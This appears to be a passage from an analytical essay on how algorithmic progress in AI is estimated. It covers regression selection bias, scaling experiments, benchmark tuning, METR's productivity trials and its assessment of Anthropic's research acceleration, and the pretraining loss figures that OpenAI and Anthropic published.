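ln L = ln B − β × ln D − β_year × Y − β × ε

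The analyst can't see ε and regresses ln L on ln D and Y alone. Four quantities determine what happens:

- r = β_year ÷ β, the true rate of progress
- m, the yearly growth of ln D
- V, the variance of ln D around its time trend
- s, the covariance between ln D and ε

Because ε is unrelated to the date, its best prediction from the two observed variables is (s ÷ V) × ln D − m × (s ÷ V) × Y. Substituting this into the equation shows what the regression finds in a large sample:

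β̂ = β × (1 + s ÷ V)

β̂_year = β_year − β × m × s ÷ V

Both coefficients are biased, in opposite directions. Dividing one by the other gives the estimated rate and its error:

r̂ = (r × V − m × s) ÷ (V + s)

r̂ − r = −(r + m) × s ÷ (V + s)

Whitfill's theorem shows that the bias has the opposite sign to s if datasets have grown over time, more data lowers loss, algorithms have improved, and s is greater than −V. Under these conditions, the regression understates algorithmic progress when developers with better algorithms use more data, and overstates it when they use less.

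Suppose that true progress is 0.45 per year, ln D grows by 1.0 per year and V is 4:

| | s = +1 | s = 0 | s = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect of data, β̂ | 1.25 β | β | 0.75 β |
| Estimated effect of a year, β̂_year | 0.20 β | 0.45 β | 0.70 β |
| Estimated progress per year | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.93 |

The selection in this example is not extreme. With s = +1, a developer with ten times the typical amount of data for the date has algorithms about 1.8 times as efficient, yet the estimate is barely a third of the true rate. With s = −1, the estimate is about twice the true rate.

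In all three columns, β̂_year + m × β̂ equals 1.45 β, so the regression gives the correct yearly fall in log loss as long as data keep growing at the old pace. It only splits that fall incorrectly between data and time. Collinearity also affects this split, but it makes the split imprecise, which more models would help correct, while selection bias stays the same however many models the analyst collects.

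Whitfill also simulated the problem using the dataset sizes and dates that Ho and colleagues had collected, setting true progress at 45% per year. The average estimate was 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and log dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures are only illustrative because they depend on how much hidden quality varies between developers, which Whitfill had to assume.

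The sign of the correlation is unknown. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because good data engineering goes along with algorithmic skill. But a company whose algorithms already put it ahead has less reason to scale up. Anthropic's recent statement that most of its 2026 models used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP is consistent with this, if the company is right that it trains more efficiently than its competitors. However, Anthropic is only one developer, and its 2026 models came out after the period that Ho and colleagues studied.

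### Two exponents, 0.37 and 0.04

Whitfill gauges the size of the bias by comparing two estimates of the exponent β. Experiments that vary the data and keep the algorithms fixed, which selection cannot affect, give about 0.37. Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. The rate of progress has β in its denominator, so a first-pass correction would divide their rate by about nine, cutting growth from 0.9 per year to 0.1. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, accepts that this is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

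The 2024 paper had already reported the gap and attributed it to the scale of the models. About 80% of the models with known compute used between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP. In that range, the Chinchilla law and an older scaling law with much smaller exponents have similar slopes, so they are hard to distinguish using the data.

The factor of nine is probably too large. It corrects β but not β_year, although selection distorts both in Whitfill's formulas. To turn 0.37 into 0.04, s ÷ V would have to be −0.89. The formulas then give a positive true rate of progress only if ln D grew by less than 0.11 per year. If ln D grew by 1.0 per year, algorithms would have to have worsened by 0.79 per year. That is implausible for a decade that included the invention of the transformer, so selection cannot explain most of the gap, at least in this simplified model.

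The low exponent may be partly explained by the equation leaving out the irreducible loss, E. Suppose a model has a loss of 3, of which 1.9 is irreducible. The remaining 1.1 shrinks with an exponent of 0.37, but the total shrinks with an exponent of only about 0.14. β_year falls by a similar proportion, so the ratio between the two, which gives the rate of progress, hardly changes. Ho and colleagues did refit their equation with an irreducible loss and got similar exponents, but their fit put that loss at about zero, while controlled studies on web text find 1.7 to 2.0. A low exponent is therefore weak evidence that the rate of progress is wrong. The general objection still applies, and errors of a factor of two or three in either direction remain quite possible.

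### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoided the selection problem by training the models themselves. They tried to identify which innovations could add up to a 22,000-fold gain. The revised 2026 version consists of tests of single components, scaling experiments, and an extrapolation to 2023 compute levels.

The component tests changed one part at a time in a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured the compute needed to reach the same loss. A newer normalisation method, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range, reduced compute the most, by a factor of 1.87. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, reduced it by a factor of 1.67, and a newer way of encoding word order reduced it by a factor of 1.44. Changing the learning rate schedule made almost no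 difference.

The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes since 2017 gives a predicted gain of 3.55×, but the measured gain was only 1.33× when all four were reversed together. The full set of tested changes, including the switch from recurrent networks to transformers, gave 7.9×. Published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs raise the total to about 76×, still 290 times smaller than 22,000×.

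The scaling experiments suggest where the rest could come from. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the leading type of recurrent network before 2017, at a range of sizes and fitted

L − 1.9 = a × C^(−α)

where C is training compute. The exponent α was 0.093 for a modern transformer, 0.089 for one with the older components, and 0.067 for the LSTM. The similar exponents of the two transformers mean that the newer components help by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's lower exponent means that it falls further behind as compute grows. Setting the two curves equal shows that the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so it rises about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9× at one loss level and 29× at a lower one.

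The other innovation whose value grows with scale is a change in how developers divide compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended putting most extra compute into parameters. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that parameters and data should grow together. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the switch instead of measuring it, and assumed developers had followed the 2020 advice, which is unclear for many models.

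They then extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the 2020 division of compute | 352× |
| Switch to the Chinchilla division | 3.7× |
| All other changes, including mixture of experts | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a log scale. The total is about 2.1× per year and is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that data selection, tokenisers, many small innovations or errors in their exponents might explain the difference.

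The experiments reached about 10¹⁸ FLOP for transformers and stayed under 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, according to Epoch AI's review, so the curves extend four to five orders of magnitude past the data. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction. The total estimated gain ranges from 485× to 35,860× if the curves keep their measured values at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and from 17× to 2.16 million× if only the exponent changes. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in every case, but its size is close to unknown. Researchers have also put far less effort into tuning LSTMs at scale than transformers, and better settings might narrow the gap.

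The regression by Ho and colleagues gives a very different figure for the transformer, a gain of about 7× at 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly the same at 10²². Its formula lets the transformer reduce loss only by a fixed proportion, so it cannot represent a different scaling exponent. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, the regression counts gains from growing compute as progress over time, and a developer with little compute would not get the 22,000×. Gundlach and colleagues estimate total algorithmic gains of only about 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP, less than the 32× they expect from hardware over a decade under Moore's law.

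### Which older model to compare with

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. Compared with LSTMs, the efficiency of the series appears to grow about 63% per year, because the LSTMs fall further behind at each new scale. Compared with ordinary dense transformers, the advantage is a constant 2×, so the growth rate is zero. Both calculations are correct, but only the second shows what a developer already using transformers gained from further innovation, which in this example is a one-time doubling.

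A simpler method has a similar problem, because its estimate depends on which reference model the analyst picks. The analyst takes an old model, finds later models that match it with less compute, and measures how fast the requirement falls. Ho and colleagues tried this with three reference models and found that the compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 6.9 months for Gopher, and 5.9 months for GPT-2. The longest halving time is 2.5 times the shortest, and the data provide no basis for preferring one reference model over another.

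### Training data made for the test

Better data also lower the compute needed to reach a given score, and most estimates count this as algorithmic progress. Developers can choose data that resemble the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the evaluation during training, such as adding many multiple-choice questions because the benchmark consists of them. The term does not mean leaking the test questions, and the paper does not treat the practice as misconduct.

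The effect on measured progress can be large. On MMLU, newer models appear to reach higher accuracy than older ones with the same pretraining compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems gave all the models the same extra training on relevant tasks before testing them. In the resulting chart, old and new models follow the same scaling law. An analyst who used the raw scores would have reported algorithmic progress that disappears after this adjustment.

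This problem affects estimates based on exam questions more than those of Ho and colleagues, who measured loss on ordinary text, which developers had less reason to target. The choice of training data can still affect their results. In one case they cite, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model lowered its perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. Perplexity is e^L, and in their estimates a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 10%, so this change in data was equivalent to nearly four years of progress. They expect it to have affected only a few models in their sample.

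In discussing benchmark scores, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages. Millidge thinks Llama 2 would probably win easily on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. The newer data count as progress in a forecast about mathematics and coding, but someone forecasting performance on work that no benchmark covers should expect slower improvement.

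*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests for this kind of tuning by comparing models' estimated capabilities on benchmarks for which large developers have reported scores with those on benchmarks for which they haven't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is somewhat reassuring, but the test covers only 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later, and it would miss tuning that raises scores on both groups, such as heavy training on code.

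Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran an experiment to separate the effects of data and model design. They took a publicly documented training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At that scale, switching from the oldest to the newest data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and switching recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 per year. The product of the separate factors is 44, so these gains overlap as well.

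Their score averages ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, and the filter used to build the newest dataset was trained to keep text that improves model performance. The share due to data might therefore be smaller on other tests. It might also be smaller at larger scales, because a large model can absorb mediocre text that would waste a small model's capacity.

### From 1.6× to 20× per year

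The highest rates come from benchmark scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* writes the capability of a model as k × ln C + b, where k is the return to compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb per year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year by a factor of

e^(Δb ÷ k)

With the average k of 0.168 from Meta's three model families and Δb of 0.297 for the most capable models, the factor is about 6. The paper also follows the models with the highest b at each date, whether or not they were the most capable overall. For these, the central estimate is 9× per year, in a range of 3× to 40×.

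Most of that range comes from differences in the estimate of k, which is in the denominator of an exponent. For the models with the highest b, the k estimated from Llama 2 gives 4× per year, and the lower k from Llama 3.1 gives 30×. Estimating k across all models with known compute, rather than only within families, raises it to 0.22 and lowers the rate to 3.5×. This pooled estimate uses many more models, but its k is probably too high because later models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms.

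The 9× figure has its own selection problem. A model's b is its capability minus the part that compute explains, so underestimating its compute by a factor of three raises b by 0.18 units, more than seven months of progress at 0.297 units per year. Picking the models with the highest b at each date therefore favours models with underestimated compute. If the errors are larger for recent closed models, the estimated trend will be too steep.

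Distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger "teacher" model, can have the same effect, because most compute figures leave out the teacher's training compute. In Epoch AI's example, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, which looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain if the analyst ignores the teacher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes known distilled models from its main estimate, but developers often don't disclose which models are distilled.

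| Source | Method | Growth per year | Compounded over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57× | 4× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 2.1× | 9× |
| Ho and colleagues | Regression of loss on size and date | 2.7× | 20× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with highest b, k from all models | 3.5× | 43× |
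| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models, k within families | 6× | 216× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with highest b, k within families | 9× | 729× |
| Epoch AI | Anson Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 1,000× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Regression of capability on compute and date | 20× | 8,000× |

These rates do not all measure the same thing. Ho and colleagues studied only pretraining, while benchmark scores also reflect some of the gains from post-training, which have been large since reasoning models appeared. Anson Ho gives an 80% interval of 2× to 50× for the 10× guess and, after updating the data, a wider interval of 1.5× to 64× for the 2024 estimate.

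Epoch AI still finds it plausible that software improves severalfold each year, partly because different methods agree on this. But almost all the methods use overlapping records of released models and would share any bias in them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. As one supporting example, Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU with the same amount of training compute. It derives a rate of 2× to 5× per year from such comparisons. However, the advantage of newer models on MMLU disappeared after Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for practice.

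Comparing individual models released close together can produce badly wrong estimates of algorithmic progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Treated as a monthly rate, that fivefold gain would compound to 5¹², or about 244 million times, per year. But OpenAI and xAI had made different choices about scale, and the gap in efficiency between them had probably existed before either model came out.

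Forecasting what would happen if training compute stopped growing requires a rate of algorithmic progress measured at fixed scale. The estimates of 6× and above come from years when compute was growing fast, so they may include gains that are only possible with larger runs. Patel and Han compared models at fixed scale, but their largest runs used about a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's estimated compute, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

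## What developers report about themselves

Only AI companies can see how their unreleased models perform or how much AI helps their own researchers. Outsiders learn about both from staff surveys, risk reports, investor filings and the system cards that companies publish with new models. The company decides which figures to collect and publish, and usually knows who will read them. Staff may also be sincerely mistaken about how much AI helps them, and METR has tested how accurately people judge this.

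### Believed and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers. They had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. With AI, most chose the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models in early 2025. The programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not inflate the result by splitting work into smaller pieces or producing more lines of code. They completed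 246 tasks, 136 of them with AI allowed. The quantity of interest was

S = E[time with AI allowed] ÷ E[time without AI] − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time.

| Source of the estimate | S |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| Participants, before the tasks | −24% |
| Participants, after the study | −20% |
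| Measured in the trial | +19% (95% interval +2% to +39%) |

The participants believed afterwards that they had worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it. They had actually worked 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of 1.5.

The developers were reasonably good at estimating how long tasks would take. Forecast and actual times had a correlation of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But to judge AI's effect on a task done with it, a developer has to compare the task with how it would have gone without AI, which nobody observes. Staff surveys about productivity rely on the same comparison.

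Becker and colleagues found evidence that five factors contributed to the slowdown, including the participants' deep knowledge of their own code and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, of which they accepted fewer than 44%. Most of these factors wouldn't apply to a new project or a better model, so the 19% slowdown is a poor guide to 2026. Developers' misjudgement of their own speed may have lasted longer than the slowdown.

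### Programmers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together submitted more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) estimated that using AI changed task completion time by −18% for the returning programmers (interval −38% to +9%) and −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). METR thinks the true time saving is probably larger but calls these data very weak evidence of its size.

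The trial was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. More programmers than before declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the rule. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long any one task had taken.

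Even a modest number of withheld tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose that AI saves 4% of the time on submitted tasks, and that withheld tasks make up a fifth of all work, measured in hours without AI. If AI does the withheld tasks in a tenth of the time, the total time needed is

0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.79

The true saving is 21%, but the trial's estimate is less than a fifth of that. Randomisation makes the comparison fair among the tasks that people submit, but the tasks they don't submit are missing not at random.

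### From merged code to research speed

Companies can also count output. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, meaning that they added that much more to the company's shared code. Kwa (2026) asked what this would imply for the output of a researcher, U, using a standard economic formula:

U = M^β

M is the increase in code and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is 2.83. Kwa also tried formulas in which coding and other work are better or worse substitutes for each other, and U stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over the plausible range. U depends much more on β, which Kwa set at roughly the median of what people found reasonable. With M still at 8, U is 1.9 if β is 0.3 and 4.3 if β is 0.7.

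The larger problem is that eight times as much code may not be eight times as valuable. In METR's first trial, programmers produced between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks with AI. Kwa takes the middle of that range, 1.83, assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code most, and gets a U of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code they would never have bothered with by hand, such as a web page for viewing a single experiment. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with it.

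In March 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic's staff was that AI multiplied their output by four. On one straightforward reading, given in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI would be worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in each hour. Redwood Research considers this very unlikely.

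Faster researchers do not speed up a company's progress by the same factor, because research also needs compute. Kwa cites a rough rule from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

R = L^0.55 × K^0.45

One rule estimates the speed-up in research and development from the speed-up in labour and the increase in compute. With compute unchanged, a 2.83-fold labour speed-up makes research 1.77 times as fast, which could explain why Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that AI had fallen "well short of" doubling its overall pace. But the fourfold labour speed-up from the staff survey would make research 2.1 times as fast, which conflicts with that statement. If the rule is about right, either the staff overestimated or Anthropic was too cautious.

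METR had already criticised how Anthropic used such surveys. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as part of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion, but only because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that outsiders cannot see.

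### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR then got access to Anthropic's internal data. METR staff carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, which reproduces METR's November 2026 report in German. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the list of what they could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output by team, spending on AI agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic held back a few items it considered too sensitive.

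The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. As hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, describes it, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, joined to Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public scores, so a model's AECI is not directly comparable with its public ECI. To detect acceleration, Anthropic fits two joined straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one:

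acceleration = b₂ ÷ b₁

METR estimates that AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This wider range makes sense because the confidence interval for the ratio doesn't account for uncertainty about whether AECI measures the right thing.

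METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025, the baseline for the estimated acceleration, may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was a quarter higher than the measured one, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to 1.5. METR also warns that AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, on which progress may be faster than elsewhere. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. The METR staff who worked on the project still disagreed with one another after seeing the evidence.

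#### The effect of unreleased models

The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three of them, codenamed Model 2 (training ended in July 2026), Model 3 (August–September) and Model 4 (September–October).

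The unreleased models show that Claude Mythos was not just a single jump in an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. Mowshowitz points out that one could argue it was from the released models alone. This is one of the few measurements of how missing models affect a trend, and a handful of models from one company changed the estimate by 12%.

The correction could also overshoot if the dates are inconsistent. For example, an analyst might date released models by their release and unreleased ones by the end of their training. If companies usually take two months to release a finished model, the later line would gain two extra months of progress, which adds about a sixth to a year's growth without any real acceleration.

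#### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase in the speed of progress, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Under Greenblatt's rule, this implies a labour speed-up of 2.6, or 3.2 if AI caused all of the acceleration, assuming that compute did not contribute. Staff gave far higher estimates in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months before. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and individual gains do not necessarily make the company faster.

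Under the same rule, a twelvefold labour speed-up would make research 3.9 times as fast, about twice what AECI shows. Overconfidence as large as in the first METR trial would explain only part of the difference, since dividing 12 by 1.5 still leaves an eightfold speed-up. Staff may have been thinking mainly of the tasks that AI does best, or counting work that they wouldn't otherwise have done. They also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and rarely makes important contributions unaided, which is hard to reconcile with twelvefold productivity across a whole job.

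The assessment surprised people who follow the field closely. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR also found no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress within 12 months. However, its view of these bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it is not confident in the finding.

### What Anthropic removed and why

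METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could freely publish its broad conclusions and could disclose that the redactions affected the evidence behind them. METR wrote that the public must therefore rely on METR's judgement more than it considers ideal.

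Redactions had mattered much less in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where noted, no company had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. That report dealt with the risk of AI agents acting without permission inside the companies, whereas Anthropic's later redactions concerned what makes its models improve faster, which is valuable information to competitors.

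Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, said the information was withheld because it was commercially sensitive and because publishing it would have shown others how to go faster, which would increase the risks that METR worries about (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. Both reasons are plausible, but they mean that the more a fact explains about the speed of progress, the more likely it is to be withheld, which leaves forecasters with a biased sample.

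On 14 August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR read the public and private versions of the report, along with some other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

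Anthropic's sentence may still be accurate, because it concerns the effect of AI alone, which METR's October figures imply is about 1.7 times. But "not yet twice as fast" could mean a speedup anywhere from 1.1 to 1.9 times. With a trend of 10 index points a year, a speedup of 1.2 times yields 24 points over two years, and 1.8 times yields 36. A forecaster who was reassured by the public wording would have chosen a number near the bottom of that range. Anthropic's later figures were higher. Mowshowitz notes that the system card for Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's report, estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times.

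METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture. The architecture redactions could hide part of the explanation for efficient training.

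### The published loss figures

In late 2026, OpenAI published a kind of data that companies usually treat as a trade secret. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Loss, or log-perplexity, is

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln pᵢ

where n is the number of tokens in a test text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.99, the figure for GPT-3.5, corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. GPT-4 reached 0.91, or 40%. OpenAI's models began to solve important open problems in mathematics at about 0.76, or 47%.

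Mowshowitz observes in thezvi that loss in the series hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Outsiders could previously only infer this. The flat loss means that most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining, which agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Loss has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3. OpenAI attributes the recent acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to automation. That is a smaller role for AI than METR found at Anthropic, though the two companies were describing different measures.

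Anthropic published its own loss figures on 4 December, in Kaplan's article on pacing the frontier, to argue against using loss as an industry speed limit. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but AECI scores of 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's models show the same pattern:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
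| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that loss misses gains from reasoning, but argues that unexpected new abilities appear in the models with the lowest loss. Past results give this some support, although Pachocki matched abilities to loss levels after the fact and writes that nobody could have known the levels in advance.

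#### Tokenisers and held-out code

The figures may not be comparable even within OpenAI. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, and GPT-4o used a newer one. Mowshowitz relays a concern that the chart may not correct for the switch. A tokeniser that packs more text into each token makes each token harder to predict, so loss per token rises even if the model is no worse. One remedy is to report bits per byte:

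BPB = L × (tokens ÷ bytes) ÷ ln 2

If the newer tokeniser needs 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale. The real fall from GPT-4's 0.91 would then be nearly 6%, but without a correction the chart shows almost no progress. Part of the flat stretch, and of the contrast with 2026, could therefore be a measurement artefact.

The test text is another source of doubt. OpenAI used a fixed snapshot of its own code that it had held out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out data is small. He also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out. OpenAI warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what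 they were trained on. New models could have the opposite problem, because a company that adds a lot of code to its training data will lower its loss on code by more than it improves the model in general.

Nobody knows the lowest possible loss on this text either. If the floor is 0.6, the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 was almost half of the possible reduction. If the floor is 0.3, it was about a quarter. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but without knowing the floor, an outsider can't tell how much harder that range will be to reach.

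Comparisons between companies require the same text and tokeniser. Microsoft met both conditions because OpenAI let it use the test set, and it reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Other developers would need similar access or a shared public test to make the same comparison.

### Decisions that react to other decisions

Forecasts of what companies will release, spend and disclose usually assume that the companies will behave roughly as before. Claude Mythos shows how many things can affect a release. Anthropic had finished training it by March 2026, and the public found out because a wrong setting exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, as The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) recounts. Drafts among them described the model as very expensive to run and laid out a slow rollout because of its hacking abilities.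 R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* gives a shortage of compute as another likely reason for restricting it. The Decoder also expected Anthropic and OpenAI to time their strongest releases around their planned stock market listings. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. A trend fitted to release dates would be stable only if the delay between training and release stayed about the same, and that delay can change for reasons that have little to do with how fast the technology improves.

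Spending depends on revenue and on what investors will fund. Todd estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown 3–4× per year and Anthropic's 10×. If those rates stayed fixed at 3.5× and 10×, growth in their combined revenue would still rise with Anthropic's share, from 4.8× per year when Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue to 7.4× when it has three-fifths. A forecaster who sees only the total might mistake this acceleration for a change in behaviour. Companies also use their spending projections, such as those OpenAI gave its investors, to raise money.

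What a developer tells investors can differ from what it tells the public. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Anthropic says in the filing for its stock market listing that this call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". The filing is the better guide to what Anthropic has committed itself to, because investors can sue over a misleading one. Anthropic might still slow down, but a forecaster shouldn't assume so on the basis of the essay.

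Developers also influence what their rivals disclose. Microsoft and Anthropic published loss figures after OpenAI did. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei describes a similar effect in hiring. Anthropic asks new recruits who chose it for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then tend to take more interest in the practice. Such responses are hard to predict, even for close observers. Mowshowitz thought securities law might keep Anthropic from publishing its loss figures until 14 December, when the quiet period after its listing ends, but Anthropic published them ten days earlier.

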